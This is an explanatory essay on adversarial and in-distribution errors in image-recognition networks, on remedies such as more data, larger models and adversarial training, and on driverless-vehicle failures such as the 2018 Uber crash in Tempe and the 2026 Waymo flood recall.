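However, the decoder only approximates the distribution. Some of its letters were too irregular to belong to the dataset, and most of its adversarial images of faces did not look very realistic. The decoder probably also omits some images that the distribution includes. Like the network under attack, it learned from a finite sample, so it is likely to be worst at the rare kinds of image that the sample lacks.

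Stutz and colleagues argue that errors on the manifold are generalisation errors, or errors on new inputs from the training distribution. Their experiments support this. When they increased the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold search fell together, while the success rate of ordinary noise attacks hardly changed. Such errors may still not show up in a test score, since they can be as rare as the wet-road scene or rarer.

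### Rendered objects with a known distribution

Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, avoided the approximation by generating images from a distribution they specified. They used a graphics program to render about 0.5 million images of 3D objects in 11 categories, with 1,000 images per object. Ten numbers describe the camera's position, the point it looks at, which way is up, and its field of view. Eleven more describe each light's position, aim, size and colour, and every scene has one to four lights. The researchers drew these numbers from fixed, mostly uniform distributions. They gave all objects the same plain material and kept the background constant, so a network could not use texture or scenery as a cue.

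The search method, CMA-Search, starts from the parameters of an image that the network classifies correctly. In each round, it draws several variants from a normal distribution around the current parameters, renders them and runs the network on each. If the network misclassifies one, the search ends. Otherwise, the variants with the lowest probability for the correct category determine the centre and spread of the next round's distribution, for up to 15 rounds. The search stays within the original parameter ranges. It needs no gradients, which helped because gradient-based methods worked poorly with so few parameters.

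When the search changed the camera, it found a nearby error for 71% of the images that a ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, classified correctly. The mean shift was 1.83% of the parameter range. When the search changed the light instead, it found errors for 42% of the images, with a mean change of 6.52%. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, did worse, with nearby camera errors for 85% of its correctly classified images and light errors for 65%. The test also included two convolutional networks designed to give the same answer when an object moves sideways in the image.

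| Network | Accuracy on familiar objects | Camera errors found | Mean camera shift | Light errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 2.22% | 25% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.79% | 36% |
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% |
| DeiT, distilled (transformer) | 64% | 86% | 1.22% | 55% |
| DeiT (transformer) | 63% | 85% | 1.27% | 51% |
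| Vision transformer | 58% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% |

Madan and colleagues also plotted the camera and light parameters of the random images that the networks misclassified, and found no clear pattern. People have more trouble with upside-down objects and unusual viewpoints, but the networks' errors were spread over the whole range. These inputs therefore differ from edge and corner cases as EASA defines them. Under a uniform distribution, no camera angle is rarer than another, so a misclassified image may have no rare value in any parameter.

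The half a million images were still sparse. Dividing each of the three coordinates of the camera position into ten steps gives 1,000 cells, with about one image per cell for each object. The images are even sparser when the camera's direction, its tilt and the scene's lighting are included.

### How much of this is ordinary error?

The ResNet18 was only 75% accurate on new images of objects it had trained on. If errors were independent, ten random images would include at least one error 94% of the time. Errors on neighbouring views are not independent, but a search that renders many images close to a correctly classified one still has a good chance of finding an error in a network this weak. It is perhaps more surprising that the search found no error in 29% of cases.

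The table supports the same conclusion. Camera errors rise almost exactly as accuracy falls, from 45% for the most accurate network to around 85% for the three transformers. This suggests that much of the difference between architectures comes from how well each had learned the task. It would help to know how often random camera shifts of the same size cause an error, because the difference between that rate and 71% would show how much the search contributes.

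The percentages are also imprecise. Madan and colleagues averaged ten repeats of 20 starting images each. If all 200 images were different, the standard error on 71% would be about 3 percentage points. If the repeats used the same 20 images, it would be about 10 points. In either case, sampling error could explain the difference between 53% and 58%, but not the one between 45% and 85%.

A shift of 1.83% may not always look small. The camera can be 0.5 to 8 units from the centre of the scene. If the percentage is of the full 16 units from one side to the other, the mean shift is about 0.3 units. That is slight for a distant camera, but more than half the closest camera's distance from the centre.

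To test natural photographs, Madan and colleagues replaced the renderer with a network that predicts how a photograph would look from a slightly different position. They found errors for a ResNet18 on ImageNet and for CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned images. The view-predicting network had not been trained on ImageNet and sometimes produced blurred images, which they excluded. They describe the adversarial examples as only approximately in-distribution, so this method has the same problem as the learned decoder.

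I therefore think the rendered images are good evidence that in-distribution adversarial inputs exist for object recognition, but not a good estimate of how common they are for an accurate detector.

### Points in high-dimensional boxes

The other experiments by Madan and colleagues use points from two boxes instead of images. Every coordinate is a random number between −10 and 10 in one class and between 20 and 40 in the other, so a single coordinate is enough to tell the classes apart. The networks scored above 99% on random test points, yet until the training set became very large, the search found an error inside the box from nearly every starting point.

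The number of training points needed for robustness grew almost a hundredfold between 20 and 100 dimensions. In 500 dimensions, the networks were still not robust after training on 10 million points. Adding 20,000 of the discovered errors to 100,000 training points in 100 dimensions made no difference, as the search still found errors every time.

A simple calculation shows how a network can fail at such an easy task. In 500 dimensions, the coordinates of a random point in the lower box almost always average close to 0, with a standard deviation of 0.26. Among 5 million such points, the highest average would be about 1.3, although the box extends to points whose average is 10. A network that assigned everything with an average above 5 to the upper box would fit all its training data and still be wrong about a whole corner of the lower one. In 20 dimensions the averages vary more, and even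 50,000 points would reach an average of about 5, which leaves less room for a misplaced boundary. (A trained network's boundary need not depend on the average alone.)

If the data don't determine where the boundary lies, something else must. Madan and colleagues took one network that had turned out robust after training on 100,000 points in 20 dimensions, and varied one source of randomness at a time. The search succeeded from 14% of starting points when they only repeated it, 22% when they varied the randomness of the training algorithm, 8% when they drew new training data, and 99% when they used new initial weights. The network's robustness evidently came from its particular initial weights, though the experiment does not show what was special about them.

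### The concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an equally artificial task for which they could prove a theorem. The network must classify points by which of two concentric spheres they lie on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. In 500 dimensions, they trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million test points.

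They then searched for errors with gradient steps, rescaling the point after each step to keep it on its sphere. Every error they found was therefore in-distribution and had an unambiguous correct label. The nearest error they could find was on average 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the search stopped finding errors once the network had trained for long enough.

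The theorem concerns the set of misread points on the inner sphere. If this set has probability m, then the mean distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

z / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and z is the normal quantile of 1 − m, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability m. The argument has three steps:

- Of all error sets with probability m, the one that is furthest from the other points on average is a cap, the piece of the sphere that a flat cut removes. This is a known result in geometry.
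- In high dimensions, the height of a random point along any given axis is approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. A cap with probability m therefore begins at a height of z/√n.
- Most points have a height close to 0, so they are about z/√n from the edge of the cap.

For n = 500 and m = 0.001, z is 3.09 and √n is 22.4, so the distance is about 0.14. Two random points on the sphere are typically √2, or 1.41, apart, as *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also derives. So a network that is right 99.9% of the time must have an error within about a tenth of that distance from a typical point, wherever its errors are. On a sphere in three dimensions, a cap with the same probability would be about 1.3 from a random point on average.

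Lowering the error rate increases this distance very slowly. Doubling it to 0.28 would require a z of 6.18, which means making errors about three million times rarer. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data, and the measured distances were all close to the theoretical limit.

The theorem doesn't apply to a network that makes no errors, and such networks exist for this task. One of the three designs computes a weighted sum of squared coordinates, and it is perfect if all 500 weights fall between 0.59 and 1. Training on 50 million points made it perfect. After training on only 1 million, 325 weights fell outside this range, but the estimated error rate was still about 1 in 10^20 because the wrong weights cancel out for a typical point. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* describes a method based on the distances between points that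 should give a nearly perfect and robust classifier from a modest amount of data. The vulnerability on the spheres therefore comes from small remaining errors, not from the task itself.

### Why adversarial inputs exist

Researchers have not agreed on why adversarial examples exist, according to a review of theories in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026). Early theories attributed them to rare pockets in the network's output or to the network's nearly linear response to small changes. Later theories differ in their predictions about inputs inside the training distribution, so these inputs are a useful way to test them.

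Madan and colleagues favour the explanation that networks make in-distribution errors on inputs close to the true class boundaries. In high dimensions, most points lie near the edge of their class, but few training points lie close enough to the edge to determine its position. If the explanation is right, the errors should form continuous regions along the boundaries. Two-dimensional slices through the box data showed this pattern, with correct answers up to a certain point and errors from there to the edge. The researchers could not draw such slices for the rendered objects, because nobody can say exactly where one object category ends and another begins. The errors on images are compatible with this explanation, but also with several others.

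The spheres do not fit this theory well, even though Madan and colleagues cite them in its support. Every point on the inner sphere is exactly 0.3 from the outer one, so all its points are equally close to the other class. The theorem establishes closeness to the network's errors, which is different from closeness to the other class.

If poor regularisation were the cause, training would have left the network's output not smooth enough, with isolated spikes of error throughout a class. The slices through the boxes show no such spikes. Madan and colleagues conclude that better regularisation would not help, but their result on initial weights casts some doubt on this. If some initial weights lead to a robust network and others do not, on the same data, then a training method that pushed boundaries towards the midpoint between the two boxes might also produce robust networks.

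Another theory is that adversarial inputs result from ordinary error under noise. Suppose a network misreads 1% of the noisy copies of a photograph, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 150,528 pixel values. If the nearby decision boundary is roughly flat, it lies 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 from the original. The noise itself has a length of about 39, so an attacker who knows the right direction needs a change only 1/170 as long. The same reasoning should apply to natural variation such as camera movement, so the more often random variation causes an error, the more easily a search should find one.

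This prediction fits the results on in-distribution inputs well. The camera errors in the rendered images rise as accuracy falls, and Stutz and colleagues found that on-manifold errors fell with test error. The prediction fits the results on engineered noise less well. Stutz and colleagues found almost no link between errors on this noise and test error, and Gilmer and colleagues note that adversarial training, which adds adversarial inputs to the training data, has made networks more robust without lowering their test error. Neither finding refutes the theory, because error on clean test images is not the same as error under noise.

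Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks rely on features that predict the label but are fragile and imperceptible to people. Noise can reverse such a feature while the object looks unchanged. If so, errors on in-distribution inputs should occur wherever a natural change, such as a new camera angle, also reverses the feature. The rendered images have plain materials and constant backgrounds, which rules out some of these features, but fine shading patterns could remain. Salvatore and colleagues object that robust networks do more than ignore certain features, since the whole set of images they assign to a class is different.

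Their own explanation concerns the size of that set. They started from random noise, adjusted it until a network assigned it to a class with at least 90% confidence, and measured in how many independent directions the resulting images varied. For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. A set that fills nearly the whole space is close to every image. Across 18 networks, those with sets that varied in fewer directions were more robust, though even the most robust had about 250.

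Some of this correlation may come from the method. A fragile network needs only a tiny adjustment to the random noise, so the resulting images vary in almost as many directions as the noise did, and the measured dimension partly reflects the network's fragility. The theory also makes no clear prediction about in-distribution errors. It implies that every photograph has a misread image nearby, but nearly all the images in these regions look like noise, which a camera would not record.

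### Whether the theorems apply to real images

The theorems assume that data are spread smoothly over a sphere, a box or a similar shape, but real images may not be. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They constructed a set with a probability of 1% whose mean distance from the data was 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had its errors at a mean distance of 1.3. Errors could therefore be about five times further away, so the geometry of the digits alone does not explain why they are so close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry, not a proof that networks cannot be robust on real images.

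One well-known theorem states that even a perfect classifier has adversarial inputs if each class is spread widely enough over the space of all possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this condition on images of seeds, food and computer-generated scenes. They estimated that the volume of the classes shrinks at least exponentially as the number of pixels grows. With classes this concentrated, the theorem's lower limit on the probability of an adversarial input falls below zero, so it rules nothing out. The volume estimates are rough because the researchers had to compute them from dozens of flipped, rotated and cropped versions of each original image.

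Attacks nevertheless became easier at higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues raised the resolution from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels and measured the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool the most robust network in 90% of cases. It fell by a factor of about 6 for images of food and more than 20 for generated images. These attacks changed pixels, so the results do not show whether in-distribution errors also become easier to find.

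An attacker needs less noise per pixel on the larger images, but more noise in total. The larger images have 39 times as many pixels, so if the squared change per pixel falls by a factor of 6 to 20, the total squared change rises by a factor of about 2 to 6.5. On the spheres, whose radius stays the same as dimensions are added, the total distance to the nearest error shrinks.

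## Do more data, larger models or adversarial training remove these failures?

When a detector misses the dark-clothed person on the wet road, developers can collect more images like that one and retrain it. They can also start from a larger network pretrained on a billion or more images, or search during training for inputs that fool the network, as an attacker would, and train it on those. All three remedies have reduced errors in experiments, but none has eliminated them.

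### Mining a fleet for rare scenes

Engineers collect rare data in a loop. Vehicles record as they drive, and software searches the recordings for scenes that meet certain criteria. People discard the false matches, and annotators label the rest. Engineers then retrain the network and send it back to the vehicles, which record the next round.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the driverless-car company Waymo searches for rare scenes. From 6,391,012 miles of driving, an automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Reviewers then kept about 30% of that, or 0.03% of the original distance. Waymo has published 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, with scenes such as debris on the road, cyclists losing control and pedestrians who are hard to see.

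This saves an enormous amount of labelling but no driving, because a vehicle still has to encounter a scene before anyone can find it in the logs. How much more driving helps depends on how rare the missing kinds are. Suppose that 10% of street images belong to rare kinds at five levels of rarity. Kinds that each have a probability of one in a million make up 2% of all images, kinds ten times rarer make up another 2%, and so on down to one in ten billion. The share of future inputs that belong to unseen kinds is then 8.5% after a million independent samples, 6.5% after ten million and 4.5% after 100 million, so each further drop of two percentage points takes ten times as much data.

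The search can also miss the scenes that matter most. Waymo's criteria rely on automatic labels, including the output of a 3D detector. If that detector misses the person on the wet road, the labels contain no pedestrian and the scene does not match the pedestrian criteria. Waymo partly avoids this problem by also selecting scenes by hand and using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to search for unusual objects. But Gemini may miss some of the same objects as the detector, and it probably flags what people would call unusual, so it could miss the yellow clothing in Koopman's example.

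### The price of oversampling

Engineers can also give more weight to the rare scenes they already have, by repeating them in training or multiplying their loss. Let p_g be the share of scene type g in the training distribution, q_g its share after reweighting, and R_g(h) the network's average loss on that type. Training then minimises

Σ_g q_g · R_g(h) instead of Σ_g p_g · R_g(h)

Giving rare images more weight in training can correct the preference for the wrong cue. In the earlier example, the pavement rule missed all 100 people on the carriageway among a million images, while the body rule missed 200 people, mostly elsewhere. If each carriageway image counts three times, the pavement rule has 300 errors and the body rule still has roughly 200, so training favours the body rule. However, the error rate on ordinary driving doubles, from 0.01% to 0.02%. That trade-off seems well worthwhile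 here, since the extra misses are mostly far away, but it won't always be.

Oversampling also distorts the network's confidence. Suppose a dark shape is a person 1% of the time, and engineers make such people ten times as common in training without adding more of the shadows that look like them. The odds in the training data rise from 1:99 to 10:99, so a network that has learned this data perfectly will output a 9% probability of a person. If the car brakes at 5%, it will now brake for every one of these shapes, although 99 in 100 are shadows.

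The average error on a mined test set also needs correcting. To recover the error rate in service, engineers have to multiply each type's loss by p_g/q_g, which requires knowing how common that type is. Waymo's 0.03% is the frequency of the mined scenes as a whole, not of each type.

Repeating an image a thousand times doesn't add information. Every copy shows the same coat and the same parked van, and the network may memorise the van. Reweighting cannot help with kinds of input that are missing from the data.

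### Larger models on rare driving scenes

A network might need fewer examples of each kind of rare input if it has already learned about people, coats and glare from other data. Many recent driving systems therefore start from a vision-language model, trained on very large collections of images and text, and adapt it to output a path for the car.

Xu and colleagues test such systems on the mined Waymo scenes. For each scene, human raters chose three possible five-second paths, at least one of them acceptable, and scored each from 0 to 10. A system whose path stays close to a rated path receives that path's score, and one that strays receives a lower score. The minimum is 4. Three systems based on the vision-language model Qwen2.5 scored 7.56, 7.74 and 7.99. Two systems that generate paths by diffusion scored 7.72 and 7.78, and a lightweight network scored 7.54.

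The kind of model therefore explains little of the difference. The best system, Poutine, used the benchmark's own score as its training reward, which probably accounts for part of its lead. It is also hard to tell from an average score how often a system fails. A system could average 7.99 by matching a perfect path in two thirds of the scenes and getting the minimum score in the rest, or by matching a path rated 8 almost every time.

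Xu and colleagues also trained a simple baseline on the mined rare scenes, which raised its score from 7.14 to 7.22 on an internal test set. Adding more cameras then raised it to 7.30, and sampling several answers per scene raised it to 7.39. The gain from rare data is small on a scale that effectively runs from 4 to 10, and some of it may be noise.

*ExceptionDrive* creates rare scenes by using an image editor to insert a hazard, such as a collapsed road surface or a pedestrian stepping out, into real recordings from the public nuScenes dataset. The benchmark contains 3,181 edited scenes, each with a marked region that the car should not enter. People checked a random sample of 168 scenes, and 163 passed. Each planner receives the same route command and driving history before and after the edit, so any change in its path comes from the image.

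Newer and larger planners had no clear advantage on this test. The seven planners tested entered the marked region in 78% to 92% of the scenes. ST-P3, a 2022 planner without a language model, did best, and DrivoR, from 2026, did worst. The four planners based on vision-language models entered the region in 79% to 83% of the scenes.

These figures probably overstate how often the planners would crash, because the benchmark judges a single planned path, whereas a car on the road would plan again many times as it approached the hazard. Knowing how often the paths from the unedited scenes cross the same regions would show how many planners reacted to the hazard at all.

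Both benchmarks test planning, so they give only indirect evidence about perception. A planner that drives into a hole may not have recognised the hole, or may have recognised it and chosen a bad path. Conversely, *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an error in one component need not affect how the whole system drives.

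Another experiment in *ExceptionDrive* suggests that recognition is part of the problem. A vision-language model chose one of five strategies, such as slowing down or stopping, and its choice was acceptable in 52% of cases. This rose to 71% when an auxiliary model first described the hazards in the same images, so the first model had evidently failed to use some of what was visible. But the auxiliary model worked from the benchmark's list of hazard types, and such a list cannot include hazards that nobody has anticipated.

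### Larger models on difficult photographs

Image classification gives cleaner evidence about recognition, although not about recognition in street scenes. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) reports results on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that researchers selected because they are hard for an ImageNet-trained classifier. A network trained only on ImageNet classified 10.2% of them correctly, compared with 61.0% for the largest network pretrained on about a billion Instagram images.

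This is a very large improvement, but the pretrained network still scored about 25 points lower than it did on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The comparison is also a little unfair to the first network, because the photographs were selected to be hard for networks like it. The pretrained network would presumably also score low on photographs chosen to be hard for it.

*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares how well 36 vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, withstand attacks that need no access to a network's internals. These attacks include random noise, geometric masks, inserted objects, and simulated image corruptions. Robustness grew logarithmically with both the amount of data and the size of the model, so each tenfold increase improved robustness by about the same amount. The training sets span a little more than four tenfold increases,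 and another would require 220 billion images.

The full version, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), shows that success rates vary widely by attack. On average, random noise fooled the models 8% of the time, inserted objects 23%, and one type of geometric mask 45%. That mask's success rate ranged from 4% to 89% across models. The models differ in architecture and training method as well as training data, so the trend can't be attributed to data alone.

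The logarithmic trend matches what the example with five levels of rarity would predict, but this may be a coincidence, because these attacks alter familiar images while the example concerns kinds of input that the data never contained.

### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training addresses the errors that random sampling hardly ever finds. Ordinary training minimises the expected loss on the images as they are. Adversarial training minimises the expected loss after an attacker has done their worst:

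min_θ E_p[ max_δ l(h_θ(x + δ), y) ], with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here θ is the network's weights. The inner maximum is the attack from the previous section, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on its result. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses ε = 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. In one training step, the algorithm attacks an image, starting from random noise within the limit and making ten moves of 2/255 per pixel. It then computes the loss on the altered image and adjusts the weights once to reduce it.

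By their calculation, this makes a training step nine times as expensive as an ordinary one. (Their actual loss also includes a term for the unaltered image, to balance robustness against ordinary accuracy.)

Researchers usually measure the result with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly despite the attacks, and a better attack could only lower it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks from the public leaderboard RobustBench with the best ordinary networks for the same images. The table gives its figures for the most robust network on each dataset. The last row shows a still more robust network from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024).

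| Images | Largest change per pixel | Robust accuracy | Accuracy without attack | Best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, RobustBench leader | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |
| ImageNet, Wang and colleagues | 4/255 | 71.0% | 83.9% | 91.0% |

*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang et al., 2025) reports a slightly higher accuracy of 71.54% on ImageNet under AutoAttack. The two results are comparable if both allowed the same change per pixel.

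Robust networks are therefore less accurate on ordinary images. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the most robust network makes about 13 times as many errors as the best ordinary one (6.4% against 0.5%). Part of this gap comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared networks with the same architecture, adversarial training lowered accuracy by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. If most drives involve no attacker, a detector that loses this much accuracy could well be more dangerous than the one it replaces.

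The CIFAR-10 figures may also be too favourable. The best networks train on huge numbers of synthetic images. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues investigate whether these images resemble the test images closely enough to inflate the scores.

### How far scaling could go

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data, fitted a formula to the results, and used it to predict the effect of more computing. Their best network reached 73.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching it would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations. By their estimate, that would take 25,000 of the fastest chips then available about 3,000 years. An extrapolation over so many orders of magnitude is very uncertain, and a better training method would change it.

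Some of the remaining errors occur because the attack changed what the image shows. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. Average human accuracy was 90.5%, close to the predicted limit, assuming that people would classify all the other images correctly. By the team's criterion, 727 of the 2,629 images no longer recognisably showed the labelled object, and some clearly showed a different one. These 727 aren't adversarial inputs, because the correct answer has changed. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5%.

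Three people from the same team are a small sample, but the finding makes sense for pictures of only 32 × 32 pixels, where changing every pixel by 3% can alter the features of an animal's face. The finding also means that 100% accuracy is the wrong target for this test.

### Robust learning can need more examples

Even an easy task can take more data to learn robustly. Suppose each input has 10,000 coordinates. The average input in one class is a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s, and the average input in the other is the same pattern with the signs flipped. Random noise with a standard deviation of 5 is added to every coordinate. A learner with a single training example can use it as an estimate of the pattern and classify a new input by whether it agrees with that estimate on balance. Each coordinate of the estimate is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels out over 10,000 coordinates,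 so the learner errs on only about 1 in 20,000 inputs.

An attacker who can change every coordinate by up to 0.5 pushes each one against the estimate, so the errors in the estimate add up instead of cancelling. The true pattern contributes about 1 per coordinate to the agreement. Because of the noise, the estimate's coordinates have an average size of about 4.1, so the attack removes 0.5 times that, or about 2 per coordinate, and the learner misclassifies nearly every input. If the learner averages ten examples, the average size falls to 1.5, the attack removes only 0.75, and the error rate under attack is about 0.4%.

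Ludwig Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in 2018 that every learning method needs these extra examples for data of this kind, and that the number needed can grow roughly with the square root of the number of coordinates. Photographs are not patterns plus independent noise, so the theorem cannot be used to calculate how many more images a detector needs. If something similar holds for images, the rare kinds would be affected most. In Feldman's theory, a network can learn to recognise a rare kind of pedestrian from one example, but learning to recognise it robustly might take ten.

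### Small pixel changes and large natural ones

Adversarial training protects against the changes that the attacker was allowed to make in training. On ImageNet, the attacker can usually change each pixel by at most 4/255, or 1.6% of the brightness range. Natural changes are often far larger by this measure. If the camera moves so that a dark coat shifts by one pixel against bright glare, the brightness of a pixel at the coat's edge might go from 0.9 to 0.1, 51 times the limit. Dimming the whole scene by 10% changes a pixel of brightness 0.8 by five times the limit. Neither change would confuse a person, but the network did not train against changes this large.

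The network could still become more robust to them as a side effect. Wang and colleagues found some transfer of this kind between different types of pixel change. They trained only against a limit on each pixel, but also tested a limit on the Euclidean length of the change, and one on the sum of all changes, which lets an attacker alter a few pixels drastically. Robust accuracy was 70.4% and 46.7% respectively, about 13 points better than the best earlier networks trained the same way. (The three limits are not equally severe, so the lower figure does not by itself measure how much protection was lost.)

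In experiments by Stutz and colleagues, more training data made errors on the data manifold harder to find but hardly affected attacks with pixel noise. This suggests that robustness to these two kinds of error can vary separately. Applying the result to changes in viewpoint, light and weather requires further extrapolation.

Engineers could keep the min-max objective and let the attacker change the camera position, sun height or rain instead of the pixels. That would target in-distribution errors directly, but it would require a renderer or a learned model of the data, and the protection would be only as good as that renderer or model. It might also take an impractical number of examples. Retraining on discovered errors made no difference in the 100-dimensional test by Madan and colleagues.

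### All three at once

Wang and colleagues also come closest to testing the remedies together, because they scaled up the data and the network while using adversarial training throughout. To reduce the compute needed, they trained mostly on small images with one or two attack steps, then finished with a short period on full-size images with three. Otherwise, the largest run would have needed about 20 times as much compute.

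The smallest network, trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, had a robust accuracy of 52.5% under a 20-step attack. A larger one that also trained on about 1.3 billion web images reached 68.2%, using 77 times as much computation. Accuracy without an attack rose from 73.0% to 83.3%. Increasing data and size together worked better than increasing either separately. Moving from the medium to the large design added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy with the original ImageNet data, but 2.2 points when training also used another 13 million images.

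The largest network, with a billion parameters, correctly classifies 71.0% of the test images under attack, as the table shows. It misclassifies 16.1% without any attack, and small pixel changes cause it to misclassify another 12.9%. This result is the strongest evidence that the three remedies can improve ordinary and robust accuracy together, although the network remains less accurate than the best ordinary ones. The tests covered photographs of single objects and three types of pixel change, but not new viewpoints, bad weather or rare street scenes. A detector trained in the same way could therefore still miss the person on the wet road.

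## What has gone wrong in driverless vehicles on public roads?

In a driverless vehicle, unlike in an image-classification test, the perception network's output feeds two further stages. Perception identifies what is around the car, prediction estimates where each road user will go next, and planning chooses the car's path and speed. An error in any of the three can cause an accident, although headline writers tend to blame perception every time.

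In the United States, most public records of these failures come from two federal agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual accidents. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and publishes the recall reports that manufacturers must submit. For a driverless fleet, a recall usually means a software update or a new operating restriction.

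Manufacturers write their own recall reports and often omit the cause. The cause field is blank in three filings from 2026, on floods, work zones and smoke, and contains only "NR" in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, which concerns Waymo vehicles that hit chains and gates. Readers have to infer the cause from the defect description and the chronology.

### A person pushing a bicycle in Tempe

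At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber vehicle struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing outside a crosswalk, but the road was dry and had street lighting, according to the summary of NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, which gave it time to react. At a steady 40 mph (64 km/h), the car would have been about 100 metres away. Smart Cities Dive reports that the system's label for her then changed several times, between "vehicle", "pedestrian" and "other". "Pedestrian" probably doesn't belong on that list, because Bus & Motorcoach News quotes the NTSB as finding that the system "never accurately classified her as a pedestrian".

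A person pushing a bicycle looks partly like a pedestrian and partly like a cyclist, so some uncertainty about the label is understandable. According to *Blind Spot*, an account of the crash from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the system reset its tracking whenever the label changed, which made that uncertainty dangerous.

A tracker predicts where something is going by comparing its present position with earlier ones. If the software discards the earlier positions whenever an object's label changes, it can detect a person continuously and still treat her as standing still. Someone crossing the road at 1.4 metres per second moves 5.6 metres in four seconds, more than the width of a lane. But if her label changes every half second, the tracker never has more than 0.7 metres of movement to work with, and it has none just after each change.

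*Blind Spot* describes the last moments as follows:

- At 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the car's lane. The system planned to swerve around her as if she were a stationary obstacle.
- Shortly afterwards, the lidar data led the system to identify a moving bicycle on a collision course. It dropped the plan to swerve, which had not allowed for any movement.
- At 1.2 seconds, the car was travelling at 40 mph. Uber's developers had disabled emergency steering and braking because both behaved erratically, so the car only began to slow down gradually.
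- About 0.2 seconds before impact, the system alerted the operator in the driver's seat.

Full braking would still have helped at 1.2 seconds. The car was then about 21 metres from her. If it could lose 7 metres per second of speed every second, which is reasonable on a dry road, it would have needed about 23 metres to stop and would have hit her at roughly 10 mph. (This ignores the moment that brakes take to build up pressure.)

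The operator was supposed to be the last safeguard, but she was watching a video on a mobile device (Fortune, 2019). Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each test vehicle to one.

Perception, prediction and planning all contributed to this crash. If the system had kept the same label for the pedestrian, it would have kept the record of her movement and might have avoided hitting her. Even this is uncertain, because Smart Cities Dive reports that Uber had not programmed the system to react to jaywalkers. More training images of people pushing bicycles could have improved the labels, but they would not have switched the emergency brakes back on or changed the rule that discarded her earlier positions.

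The scene seems to have been within the conditions in which Uber was testing. People cross city streets away from crosswalks every day, some of them with bicycles, though such scenes may have been rare in the training data.

Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have correctly identified the pedestrian its test car killed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. At that point, the car could have stopped with about a third of full braking. But Uber had studied this scene closely before making the claim, so the claim is weak evidence of how the new software would handle a different scene.

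### Floodwater that the car detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) places the event in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the vehicle detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The recall covers 3,791 vehicles that, on faster roads, may slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, and could then lose control in the water.

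This looks like a planning failure because the system had registered the hazard, but the word "potentially" leaves some doubt. Cameras and lidar measure the surface of floodwater much better than its depth, so the system may have had only a rough estimate of whether the car could get through. If it put the chance of shallow water at 80%, slowing down may have been a compromise between stopping for every large puddle and driving into deep water. In that case, either a better depth estimate or a more cautious rule for acting on a poor one could have prevented the error.

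The same day, Waymo introduced an interim fix that narrowed the operational design domain. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep vehicles away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. A road could therefore be inside the domain that morning and outside it by evening, although the network had not changed. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it submitted the report in May.

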